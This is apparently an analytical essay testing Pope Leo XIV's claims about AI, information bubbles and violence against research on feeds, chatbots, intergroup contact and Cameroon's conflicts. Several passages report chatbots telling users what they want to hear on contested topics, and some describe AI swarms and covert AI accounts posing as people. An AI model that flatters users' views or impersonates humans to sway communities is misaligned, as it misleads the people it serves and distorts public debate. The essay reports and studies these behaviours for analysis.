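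Kiddle, Kroon and colleagues (2026), in *Do news access pathways moderate filter bubbles?*, examined about a year of browsing histories donated by 179 people in the Netherlands. Search engines and social media led the same person to a wider range of outlets and topics than going straight to a news site did. This is some evidence against Leo's argument, because the automated routes led to more variety than readers' own habits did. But a wider range of outlets doesn't necessarily expose people to outside views, since the outlets may all agree.

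People also look at a wider range of material than they react to, according to the title of a paper by Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*. If so, researchers who rely on public reactions such as likes and shares will underestimate how varied people's reading is.

The evidence on exposure therefore gives little support to a literal reading of premise 4, in which people no longer meet outside views. It better fits the Arabic and Polish versions, in which people live *as if* in bubbles. But the Facebook and browsing data come from two rich countries, and Leo was speaking to students in Cameroon.

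### A bubble for one

A ranked feed selects from what other people have posted, so a cousin's link or a stranger's angry comment can still get through no matter how skewed the selection is. A chatbot writes one answer for one person in private, where nobody else can object to it. But it can also set out both sides of a dispute, and users can ask it for the best case against their own opinion.

Nguyen imagines someone who believes in the Paleo diet and chooses advisers because they believe in it too. Their agreement should count for very little, because the choice guaranteed it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's agreement is worth equally little if it adapts its answer to an opinion the user has just expressed, but it feels like a second opinion.

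In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), an early study, Sharma, Liao and Xiao tested whether chatbots make people search more selectively. They asked 115 Americans to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents, so any one-sidedness had to come from the users or from the way the system presented its results.

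People who used the chatbot asked more questions that favoured what they already thought. On the team's measure, queries leaned towards the user's own view by 15% to 16% with the chatbot and by 1.5% with the search engine. Most people typed three or four queries, so this is about one extra one-sided query for every two people. Showing links to the sources made no difference.

The chatbot users' opinions did not change significantly, and their essays were no more one-sided than the other group's. But when everyone then read one article for their side and one against it, the gap between how much they agreed with each article was more than twice as wide among the chatbot users. Perhaps people put more of their own opinion into a question when they feel they are talking to someone. Each group had 40 people or fewer, so the result needs repeating on a larger scale.

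In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot biased towards their opinion, and their questions became even more one-sided. These people did not rate the chatbot as significantly more biased than users of the neutral version did, while people whose chatbot was biased against their opinion noticed the bias. When users don't notice that a chatbot favours their opinion, the bubble is hard to leave because nothing prompts them to look for the missing views.

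Leung and Urminsky studied the same problem on a much larger scale in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025). According to Price's *Journal Article* (2025), they ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants, using tools that included Google and ChatGPT. The problem begins with how a search is worded. Search engines try to match a request as closely as possible, so someone who types "dangers of cycling" will get a list of dangers. The results then seem to confirm that cycling is dangerous, although neither the user nor the search engine has done anything unreasonable.

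Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to correct for their narrow searches helped little, and that giving them broader results worked better. PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble* describes an experiment with two chatbots based on the same model. One answered only what people asked, and the other added pros and cons. People changed their beliefs more after using the broader one and found it just as useful. These results are more encouraging for designers than for Leo, who puts his hope in educating the user.

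### What a chatbot remembers

In these experiments, the chatbot's only information about users came from their questions or from the researchers. Commercial assistants now also store facts about their users and refer to them in later conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) put statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters in ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT's answers varied with the politics it inferred. When it had no information about the user, its answers most resembled those it gave to left-leaning users.

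*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that deserve the same answer whoever asks. Each question came with stored memories, some about the user's beliefs or identity. These memories biased the median model's answer in 97% of cases. The team had used software to search for combinations that made models fail, so this figure shows that almost every model has the weakness, but not how often it matters in ordinary use. The rise of about seven percentage points that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured when a model had a profile of the user is probably a better guide to the size of the problem.

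The most detailed study is Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). He ran 7,500 conversations in which a scripted user chatted about a topic, revealed an opinion and then asked the assistant a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal. The table gives the results for abortion, where 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases, and for climate change, where 10 is the scientific consensus. An answer that described both sides without taking one counted as a refusal.

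| Assistant | Abortion: refused | Abortion: range of average answers across types of user | Climate: answer to strong sceptics | Climate: answer to those who strongly accept the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | 6.78 | 8.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
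| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None | 9.47 | 10.00 |

On abortion, a strongly liberal and a strongly conservative user of GPT-5.5 would come away with different answers, and neither could see what the other had been told. The refusals are better for openness than they may sound, because Gemma's first reply was typically a long account of both sides, which is what someone in a bubble is missing. But a refusal at the end doesn't undo the replies before it. DeepSeek and Mistral mostly declined to answer the direct question, but they had already leaned towards the user's side while the user was explaining it.

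On climate change, five of the six assistants kept to the consensus whoever was asking, although Gemma avoided taking a position in nearly half its answers to sceptics. Grok gave way to sceptics most, and about a quarter of its answers to them took their side outright.

Timoneda also asked the six assistants whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and all of them moved towards the user's taste. So they can all tell people what they want to hear, and their developers appear to have restrained this on some topics but not others. The restraint can also change without notice. When he tested Grok 3 in February 2026, it accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but in July Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

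Timoneda used scripts as the users, so he measured what assistants say, not how it affects people. Still, his results suggest a more precise version of premise 4, in which chatbots keep people from outside views much more on contested questions than on settled ones. Leo does not limit his claim this way, and he attributes the problem to simulation itself, not to choices that a developer could reverse in the next release.

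### Whether AI makes people more alike

Some critics of AI have the opposite worry, that millions of people who consult the same few models will end up with the same opinions and express them in the same prose. Some evidence supports this. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that readers judged stories written with ideas from GPT-4 to be better, but the stories resembled one another more. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with the help of an assistant biased towards one side of a question. Their writing leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions afterwards. Doležal and colleagues found that text across the web has also become more alike in meaning as AI text has spread.

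If AI models share a political leaning, their users may come to share it too. Timoneda cites a study in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a political questionnaire. In another study he cites, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 Swiss referendums, so the shared leaning may be weaker on practical questions.

AI can also draw people towards expert opinion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why chatbots talk people out of conspiracy theories. They ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans, removing possible causes one at a time. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard conversation, and by about as much when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate or halved the length of the replies. It fell by only 3.8 points when they told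 the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning.

The second experiment partly tests Nguyen's pessimism about exposure to outside views. People whose friends and family largely shared the theory still lowered their belief by 7.3 points more than a comparison group who discussed something else. The researchers also pooled this experiment with two earlier ones and found a large effect among people with little trust in AI. Nguyen uses a conspiracy theory as an example of a belief that outside evidence can't change, so these results challenge the strong version of his claim.

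However, people whose friends agree with them have not necessarily learned to distrust everyone else. Participants who had found earlier counterarguments weak also changed their minds less. And perhaps most people had not yet learned to distrust chatbots. That could change if groups teach their members which chatbots to distrust, which would extend their echo chambers to AI. Timoneda recalls that the leaders of xAI promoted their chatbot, Grok, as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke".

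Growing sameness would count against the plural in Leo's "bubbles, impermeable to one another", and it would weaken the route to conflict in premise 6, since people who agree have less to fight about. But a single circuit can be self-referential too. Nguyen borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's image of someone who reads several copies of the same newspaper and grows more confident with each. Similarly, if a thousand people agree because they all asked the same model, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's answer, and they will all share any mistake the model makes.

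Nguyen accepts that agreement of this kind can be meaningful. Most scientists believe in climate change without having analysed the data themselves, but their agreement still counts because they have good reasons to trust the specialists. A shared opinion can therefore be judged by whether it would change if the evidence did. When people move towards a consensus because a chatbot gave them checkable evidence, their opinion still depends on something outside the conversation. The case of people who adopt a writing assistant's slant without noticing is closer to Leo's fear, because their opinion lacks that connection.

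Both trends could also continue at once. People could converge on facts that the major models agree about and diverge on abortion or nationalism, where the models adapt to the user. Nobody has yet measured both effects in the same population.

### Which comes first

In the English text, weakened discernment causes the closed circles. It is at least as plausible that closed circles weaken discernment, and Leo put the bubbles first in his January message. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* cites a finding that people's own choices limit opposing content on Facebook more than the ranking does. In the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues, users asked unbalanced questions even though the documents were balanced. People with good judgement also prefer the company of friends, who tend to resemble them.

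Nguyen goes further and argues that individual judgement may not be at fault. The professors of aesthetics in his example are all reliable, but their network has a gap. He thinks that even members of an echo chamber may reason fairly well from what they have learned about whom to trust. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to distrust most of the people around them. If this is correct, a society could stop meeting outside views without any loss of discernment, and premise 4 could be true for reasons unrelated to premise 3.

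If the reverse is true and closed circles dull people's judgement, opening those circles should sharpen it. Nyhan and colleagues gave people a less like-minded feed for three months, and this did not reduce their belief in false claims. A longer or stronger change might have, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that closed circles dull judgement.

Some evidence also supports Leo's order. Costello and colleagues reanalysed their 2024 data and found that the chatbot moved people who scored high on open-minded thinking, the willingness to revise a belief in the light of evidence, by nearly 20 points, while those with low scores still moved by about 12. So people with better habits of judgement do seem more open to outside views. But the participants filled in the questionnaire on open-mindedness about twelve days after the conversation, and some may have described themselves as open-minded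 because the chatbot had changed their minds.

Doubt can also lead people back to sources they already trust, as it did with the newspaper readers in Munich. To find out which influence is stronger, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, testing their judgement and recording whom they listen to. Kiddle and colleagues had a year of browsing histories, but those don't show whether people believed what they read.

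## From fear of difference to polarization and violence

In premises 5 and 6, Leo XIV argues that closed bubbles lead to a sense of threat, which then leads to polarization and violence. Researchers study disagreement, dislike, fear and violence separately, and have repeatedly found that an experiment can change one without changing the others.

### Disagreement, dislike, threat and violence

Suppose Paul and his neighbour Esther disagree over an issue, such as taxes. If Paul would also hate to see his daughter marry someone from Esther's party, he shows affective polarization, the dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. If he believes that Esther's party will take away his vote, he perceives a threat. If he throws a brick through her window, the conflict has become violent.

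Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They also ask about marriages like the one Paul dreads, or watch how people treat opponents in games involving money, according to the review *The evolving study of political polarization*. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* reports that disagreement over issues and animosity are only moderately related, and that disagreement without animosity can be healthy, because people hear of solutions they hadn't considered. Leo presumably means animosity when he says "polarization", since objecting to disagreement would be inconsistent with recommending dialogue.

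The gap between animosity and violence is wider. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu et al.) tested short online treatments on 32,059 Americans. In the untreated group, animosity towards the other party averaged 68 on a 100-point scale, and support for partisan violence averaged 11. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced animosity, but only five reduced support for violence, by at most 2.8 points. A video of friendly contact between opponents reduced animosity the most but was not among the five most effective treatments against support for violence.

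Surveys show a similar gap between animosity and support for violence. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* (Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers of 45,095 Americans and found that about 3% supported assaulting political opponents and 1.7% supported murdering them. This support was slightly higher among the people who disliked the other party least, the opposite of what we would expect if animosity led to violence. *The July 2024 Trump assassination attempt was followed by lower in-group support* reports that Republicans' support for partisan violence fell within days of a gunman's attempt to kill Donald Trump, while their feelings about Democrats stayed the same.

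Experiments that directly change people's feelings point to the same conclusion. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* describes one in which people liked the other party more after playing a game with an unusually generous partner from that party. But laboratory studies of this type have found no direct effect on people's commitment to democratic norms.

All this evidence is about attitudes, but one person with a rifle can commit a political murder. If 1.7% of American adults really support such murders, that is more than four million people. A study of averages could easily miss whatever moves that small group. Still, the findings show that a rise in animosity is not, by itself, evidence that violence is coming.

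Leo's word "threatened" may be a better guide to the causes of violence than "polarization". The treatments that best reduced support for violence mostly corrected people's beliefs about the other side or showed politicians endorsing democratic rules. Holliday and colleagues found that people overestimated their opponents' support for breaking democratic norms, sometimes by a factor of four or five. Someone who believes that half the other party would rig an election may regard violence as self-defence. *Mind the Gap* makes a similar argument but found only two earlier studies that had directly tested whether partisans judge political violence by a double standard. Such exaggerated beliefs could plausibly survive in a closed circle, because nobody in it knows enough opponents to correct them. The bubbles Leo describes could therefore lead to violence through false beliefs about opponents,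 regardless of how much anyone dislikes them.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

The best evidence that software affects animosity comes from a study on X, formerly Twitter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published under a different title in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues rearranged people's feeds without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and sent it to the researchers' server, where a large language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for violence or for undemocratic candidates. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four of the eight. About one post in ten was hostile before the researchers changed the feeds.

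The team recruited Americans during the 2024 election campaign, and 1,256 completed the study. For a week, the team pushed hostile posts so far down some participants' feeds that they saw 91% fewer of them than the comparison group. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts to other participants' feeds, chosen to match their politics. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the thermometer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Democrats and Republicans reacted alike. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't adjusting their answers to please the researchers.

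A change of two degrees on a hundred-degree scale is small. Piccardi and colleagues point out that it equals about three years of the long-term rise in American animosity, though that reflects how slow the rise has been as much as the power of the feed. The range of uncertainty around each result nearly reaches zero. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

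Adding about 11 hostile posts a day on average made people colder towards their opponents, while removing about 85 a day made them warmer. The added posts came from the participant's own side, so people grew colder by reading what their allies wrote about their opponents. This fits premise 5 quite well, with the large exception that real people wrote the posts. The experiment did not depend on simulation, and the only AI the researchers introduced was the model they used to find the hostile posts they moved.

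In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking instead of a modified one. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They did not become more hostile to the other party.

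| Experiment | People | Length | Feelings towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant change |
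| Nyhan and colleagues: less like-minded content | 23,377 | 3 months | No measurable change |

These results can be reconciled because the experiments changed different things. Switching an algorithm on or off changes hundreds of things about a feed, and a chronological feed can still be full of hostile posts if the user follows hostile people. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostility. The Facebook experiment with like-minded content reduced uncivil language somewhat, but it mainly changed whose posts people saw. So what people read about their opponents seems to matter more for animosity than whether a friend or an algorithm put it in their feed.

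Switching X's algorithm off did not change people's opinions. While it was on, the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. An experiment that turns off a feed people have used for years may therefore find no effect even if the feed has changed them, which weakens a common defence of social media companies. Hostility might also take longer to change. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may need more than several weeks.

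### Törnberg's alternative: too much contact

Leo assumes that people turn on each other because they no longer meet. But Petter Törnberg argues in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) that social media polarize people by bringing them into contact with too many strangers.

He starts from the idea that a stable society has many conflicts that cut across one another. Paul and Esther vote differently, but they sing in the same choir and both want the quarry closed. When people deal mainly with those around them, each place develops its own mixture of loyalties. In an example from the University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), a Republican in Mississippi may resemble the Democrats next door more than fellow Republicans in Texas. Online, the Mississippi Republican meets Republicans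 from everywhere and begins to adopt the national package, including its tastes in cars and football. As local mixtures dissolve, the same people end up on opposite sides on issue after issue.

Suppose party, religion, region and football club each divide a country in half. If the four divisions are independent, two people picked at random will be on opposite sides of all four one time in sixteen. If the divisions line up perfectly, this will happen half the time. The amount of disagreement is the same in both cases, because the average pair differs on two of the four.

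Törnberg's evidence is a computer simulation of individuals who grow more alike whenever they interact. The population still split into two camps once enough of the interaction was non-local. This proves that the mechanism can work, which isn't obvious, but it doesn't establish how much of any real country's polarization the mechanism explains. In an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg said that science can't settle conclusively whether social media cause polarization, because we can't observe the same society without them. He also pointed out that American politics in the 1950s was calm partly because it excluded some people's most basic grievances. His example is a reason for anyone, including a pope, not to take polarization as proof that something has recently gone wrong.

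If Törnberg is right, premise 4 is wrong about the big social platforms, since people there are not sealed off from their opponents. Premise 5 holds up better, because Törnberg says the two sides' interactions online look like conflict, with little exchange of arguments. People could run into opponents every day and still be out of practice at dialogue.

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) describe a Twitter experiment in which they offered Democrats and Republicans money to follow an automated account for a month. Each day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the opposing side. Republicans who received the offer became more conservative, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Among the 53 who answered every question about the messages correctly, the estimated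 shift was 0.60 points. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but this could have been chance.

Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy, not hostility, and their participants read messages from prominent partisans, who are more extreme than ordinary voters, rather than meeting anyone. The study therefore doesn't show that meeting opponents makes people hate them, though writers often cite it as proof of that. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month Facebook experiment with the opposite outcome, in which seeing news from the other side's outlets reduced affective polarization. A newspaper article and a senator's attack on your party both count as "exposure to outside views", but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

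### When meeting people reduces fear

In 1954 the American psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate to reach it and have the support of the authorities. A choir meets all four conditions fairly well, while a comment section usually meets none of them.

Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies of this hypothesis in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (2006). Contact was associated with lower prejudice in 94% of them, according to *The contact hypothesis and the virtual revolution*, and the benefit usually extended to the whole group, not just the individuals people had met. Allport's conditions increased the benefit but were not necessary for it. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was small, about −0.21.

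Pettigrew and Tropp's later analysis, *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?* (2008), compared three explanations for why contact works: people learn about the other group, they become less anxious about dealing with it, and they find it easier to see things from its point of view. All three played a part, but knowledge mattered least. This finding is some of the best support for premise 5, because it implies that people who stop meeting outsiders lose something that kept their anxiety down. It also suggests that a university can't replace contact with a course about other cultures.

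Research on neighbourhoods gives a more direct link with threat. *Intergroup attitudes and contact between Spanish and immigrant-background adolescents using network analysis* cites a study by Laurence and colleagues in which people's attitudes worsened as an out-group in their community grew, but only where the groups lived apart. Greater perceived threat and poorer contact explained the change. Seeing more strangers without getting to know them frightened people, which is close to what both Leo and Törnberg say.

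Most of the early contact studies were not experiments, however, so their results may reflect tolerant people seeking out more contact. Paluck, Green and Green, in their review *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, found only 27 experiments that measured results at least a day later. The most careful recent estimate is much lower than the early ones. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, included only experiments whose researchers had publicly registered their plans in advance, so that disappointing results could not go unreported. Across the 25 experiments that isolated the effect of contact, it improved relations by 0.08 standard deviations. That is like raising the share of people who would welcome a neighbour from the other group from 50% to 54%.

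Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, reports a larger average of about 0.3 from 61 papers, but he also sees worrying signs that journals favour positive results. He concludes that the research gives little guidance on which types of contact work best. A few of the experiments that Lowe describes are suggestive, though:

- In northern Iraq, Christian footballers whom researchers placed in teams with Muslims were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. They were no more likely to visit a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul.
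- In India, playing cricket in the same team as men of other castes improved relations. Playing against them did not, and may have made things worse.
- In a factory in West Bengal, working alongside Muslims improved the attitudes of Hindus only on tasks that required constant coordination. On those tasks the mixed teams were also less productive, because working together was harder.
- At youth camps in the same state, boys who had more contact with the other religion became *less* willing to play with a stranger from it. The majority Hindus accounted for most of the effect.

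The factory result supports Leo's case. He values encounter because other people resist us and make demands on us, and in the factory that friction seems to have been what helped. The football result supports him less, because premise 5 is about fear of "anyone who is different", and although the footballers made lasting friends, their trust hardly extended beyond the people they knew. Lowe's figures imply that even well-designed contact will do some harm about a quarter of the time.

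Lowe found that the seven online experiments had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than the in-person ones, which Leo would probably not have predicted. In one, Democrats and Republicans discussed the 2020 election by text message. Three days later, they liked the other party 0.36 standard deviations more than people who had written an essay about the election on their own. The online effects may be larger because typing to a stranger is less nerve-racking than meeting one, or because people in online studies are readier to give the answer that researchers seem to want. Nearly all the online experiments were also about party politics, which may be an easier division to reduce than caste or religion. Still, they are evidence against the idea that dialogue only works in person. Participants in the online experiments, like those in the football teams, were dealing with real people.

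Efforts to reduce hostility between political opponents seldom have lasting effects. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) analysed 77 treatments for partisan animosity and found an average improvement of 5.4 points out of 100, which faded within two weeks. *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (Olson, 2025) reports that real dialogue worked best but is difficult to provide on a large scale. Sean Westwood, one of the researchers, wants schools to teach dialogue, and the team also wants politicians to behave better. Leo's remedy is education in the company of other people, which is slow and expensive, but this research does not suggest a cheaper alternative.

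Even efforts that reduce animosity may have no effect on violence. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people encountered members of their own party who disagreed with them or opponents who agreed. Neither kind of encounter significantly changed their support for partisan violence.

### AI as peacemaker and as troublemaker

If AI can make conflict worse, it can presumably also be used against it. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through free discussion among equals. It works like this:

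1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. The members criticize the winning draft, and the system writes a new one that takes their criticism into account.

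More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The final statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms and didn't just repeat the majority view. But the researchers measured agreement on issues, not whether participants liked or trusted the people they disagreed with. The participants had also volunteered for a civil exercise, and few Britons would turn violent over the questions they discussed.

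The participants never talked to one another. They wrote to a machine, which identified what they had in common. By Leo's standards this is a peculiar success, because they moved closer together without any encounter. It also gives him a reason for concern, because a council that can get a consensus statement from software in an hour may see no point in holding the meeting, and its citizens would then reach agreement without any practice in talking to one another.

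In an earlier trial, reported in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for an online chat, and used a language model only to suggest politer or clearer wording before they sent their messages. The chats went better and people showed more respect for the opposing view, although their opinions on guns stayed the same. This seems much closer to what Leo wants, since the other person was still there to answer back. Piccardi and colleagues put the same kind of model to a different use in their feed experiment and found no significant loss of user activity, which is the usual objection to calmer feeds. Platforms could already use this method to make feeds calmer or more hostile.

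The same abilities can stir up conflict. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warn about swarms of AI agents that run fake accounts with stable personalities, coordinate with one another and adapt to the communities they join. Older bots were easy to spot because they repeated themselves. A swarm could make a fringe opinion look like the common view of a town, mainly by pretending to be many people, without needing to tell any particular lie.

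This is a warning about what could happen, but part of what it describes has already been tried. In 2025, moderators of a Reddit forum for changing people's minds revealed that researchers linked to the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there over several months. Some comments came from invented characters, including a trauma counsellor, and users had argued with the software thinking it was a person.

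Swarms of this kind would be the clearest case of simulation leading to polarization in the way Leo describes. They simulate people, and if they imitated a group's opponents at their worst, they would make the group feel threatened by people who don't exist. Adding eleven hostile posts a day by real people made participants on X slightly colder towards their opponents, and an agent can write that many in a minute.

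### Social media and physical attacks

Researchers can't ethically run an experiment that might lead to assaults, so they study places where social media use differs by chance. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz did this for Germany, where there were more than 3,000 attacks on refugees over about two years around the peak of the refugee crisis. In weeks when anti-refugee posts were common on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD, attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users than in otherwise similar towns. This difference largely disappeared during local internet failures and Facebook outages. The pattern is hard to explain unless Facebook played some causal role.

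In Russia, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues used chance differences in when VK, the country's main social network, spread to each city to study its effect on hate crime. VK's founder first invited fellow students from his university in Saint Petersburg, so the network spread earlier in the cities those students came from. More use of VK led to more hate crimes in cities where nationalist parties had already been popular, but made little difference elsewhere.

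Both results concern posts that real people wrote years before ChatGPT. Together they suggest that online media contribute to violence where hatred already exists, by spreading that hatred and helping like-minded people find each other. They don't suggest that ordinary users drift from loneliness into violence, as premise 6 seems to imply. Radio, an older medium, could do far worse. David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages with and without reception of the radio station RTLM, which called for the killing of Tutsi in 1994. He estimated that its broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the genocide, with the rest due to other causes.

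### Cameroon

The day before the Yaoundé speech, Leo was in Bamenda, the largest city in Cameroon's English-speaking regions. He led a peace meeting with a traditional chief, a Presbyterian leader, an imam and a Catholic nun, according to Fortune's *Pope Leo XIV a handful of tyrants are ravaging Earth* (2026). If he had particular violence in mind when he wrote premise 6, the violence in those English-speaking regions is the obvious candidate.

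The causes of the conflict are much older than the smartphone. Britain and France divided the territory after the First World War. In 1961 the southern part of the British zone joined the French-speaking republic as one half of a federation, which the government abolished in 1972. Many English speakers felt that the state then neglected them. In 2016 lawyers and teachers protested because the government was sending French-speaking judges and teachers into their courts and schools. The authorities responded with arrests and force, and in October 2017 separatists proclaimed an independent state called Ambazonia. The National Catholic Register's *Pope in Cameroon* reports that the Holy See was asked to mediate at the height of the crisis. The fighting has killed more than 6,000 people.

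Digital media have played a part. Separatist leaders abroad used Facebook and messaging apps to raise money, call strikes and encourage fighters, and gruesome videos from both sides circulated widely. But in January 2017 the government cut off the internet in the English-speaking regions for about three months, which provided a rough test of how much it mattered. The shutdown came before the worst of the violence and did not prevent it. If anything, it gave people another grievance, since it hit the population that already felt mistreated.

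USCCB's *With candor, Pope Leo confronts Cameroon's ongoing abductions, killings* (2026) reports that separatist groups have increasingly turned to crime to finance their rebellion, and residents described kidnappers who beat their captives while relatives listened on the phone. Bamenda resident Cajetan Nfor told Peterson, in *Pope addresses ongoing kidnappings and killings in Cameroon* (2026), that people there fear "voices in the bushes." "You don't know how many there are," he said. Nfor is afraid because there are armed men near his town, not because people have lost the habit of dialogue, which is why fear spreads in premise 6.

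Online hostility fits Leo's description better in Cameroon's other main conflict, between ethnic and political camps. After the disputed presidential election of 2018, supporters of President Paul Biya and of his rival Maurice Kamto insulted each other on Facebook in increasingly ethnic terms. Kamto's supporters called Biya's "sardinards", after the sardine sandwiches handed out at rallies, and Biya's called Kamto's "tontinards", after the savings clubs associated with Kamto's ethnic group, the Bamileke. The International Crisis Group warned in 2020 that this was aggravating ethnic tension offline. The case fits Törnberg's mechanism, because a single insult now covered a person's vote, region and family. But the quarrel began with an election that many people thought Biya had stolen, and the harsher penalties for hate speech that parliament introduced in 2019 did not address that grievance.

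The presidential election of October 2025 followed a similar course. Officials declared Biya, then 92, the winner with about 54% of the vote, but his rival Issa Tchiroma Bakary also claimed victory. People died in the protests. The dispute was over who had counted the votes and whether anyone could check the count.

Simulated evidence could do serious damage in such a setting, mainly because official information is poor. In October 2024, when Biya had been out of sight for weeks and rumours of his death were spreading, the government banned the media from discussing his health. If it had published a video of him, many Cameroonians would have had good reason to ask whether it was real, much as some people in neighbouring Gabon did in 2018. Anyone who forged such evidence would be exploiting a distrust that the state had created without AI.

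Leo addressed these causes during the visit. Two days before the university speech, he told Biya and other officials that real peace needs law to be a "sure bulwark" against the arbitrary power of the rich and strong, according to Sinior's *The Epiphany of Pope Leo XIV*. He also condemned corruption and the exclusion of young people, and in Bamenda he blamed a "handful of tyrants" for ravaging the world with war and exploitation. A listener who followed him all week would have heard him put injustice first in explaining violence, and would have taken the two paragraphs on AI as an addition. Quoted alone, premise 6 seems to make lost dialogue the source of the violence. Where researchers have been able to trace attacks to media at all, lost dialogue makes more sense as one of several things that turn an existing grievance into violence.

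## Error and the relationship with truth

After Cameroon's disputed election of October 2025, a voter might have believed a false total, been unable to tell which total was true because she couldn't check the count, or not cared and repeated whichever total helped her side. In premise 7, Leo XIV says that the stake is "not merely the risk of error", but he doesn't say whether he means that people can't tell what is true or that they stop caring.

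These conditions can occur separately. Ancient astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe were wrong, but they cared enough about being right to keep careful records, which later astronomers used to correct them. The viewers who could tell real videos from AI ones only 60% of the time were presumably trying to answer correctly. But someone who repeats his party's figures without caring whether they are true will usually be right if the party has good statisticians.

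The remedies also differ. A correction helps the voter who believes a false total, and an independent count helps the one who can't tell whether the total is true. Neither helps someone much if they never depended on the figure being true.

The experiments described so far give mixed evidence on whether people have become indifferent to truth. Some of the Germans who watched a video of a politician slurring his words apparently preferred a politician who denied everything, whatever they thought of the video. But the newspaper readers in Munich read more news after failing a quiz on AI pictures, which people who had stopped caring about truth would be unlikely to do.

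### Frankfurt and Arendt on indifference

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of indifference to truth in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and pays no attention to whether it is true. Frankfurt therefore thought bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

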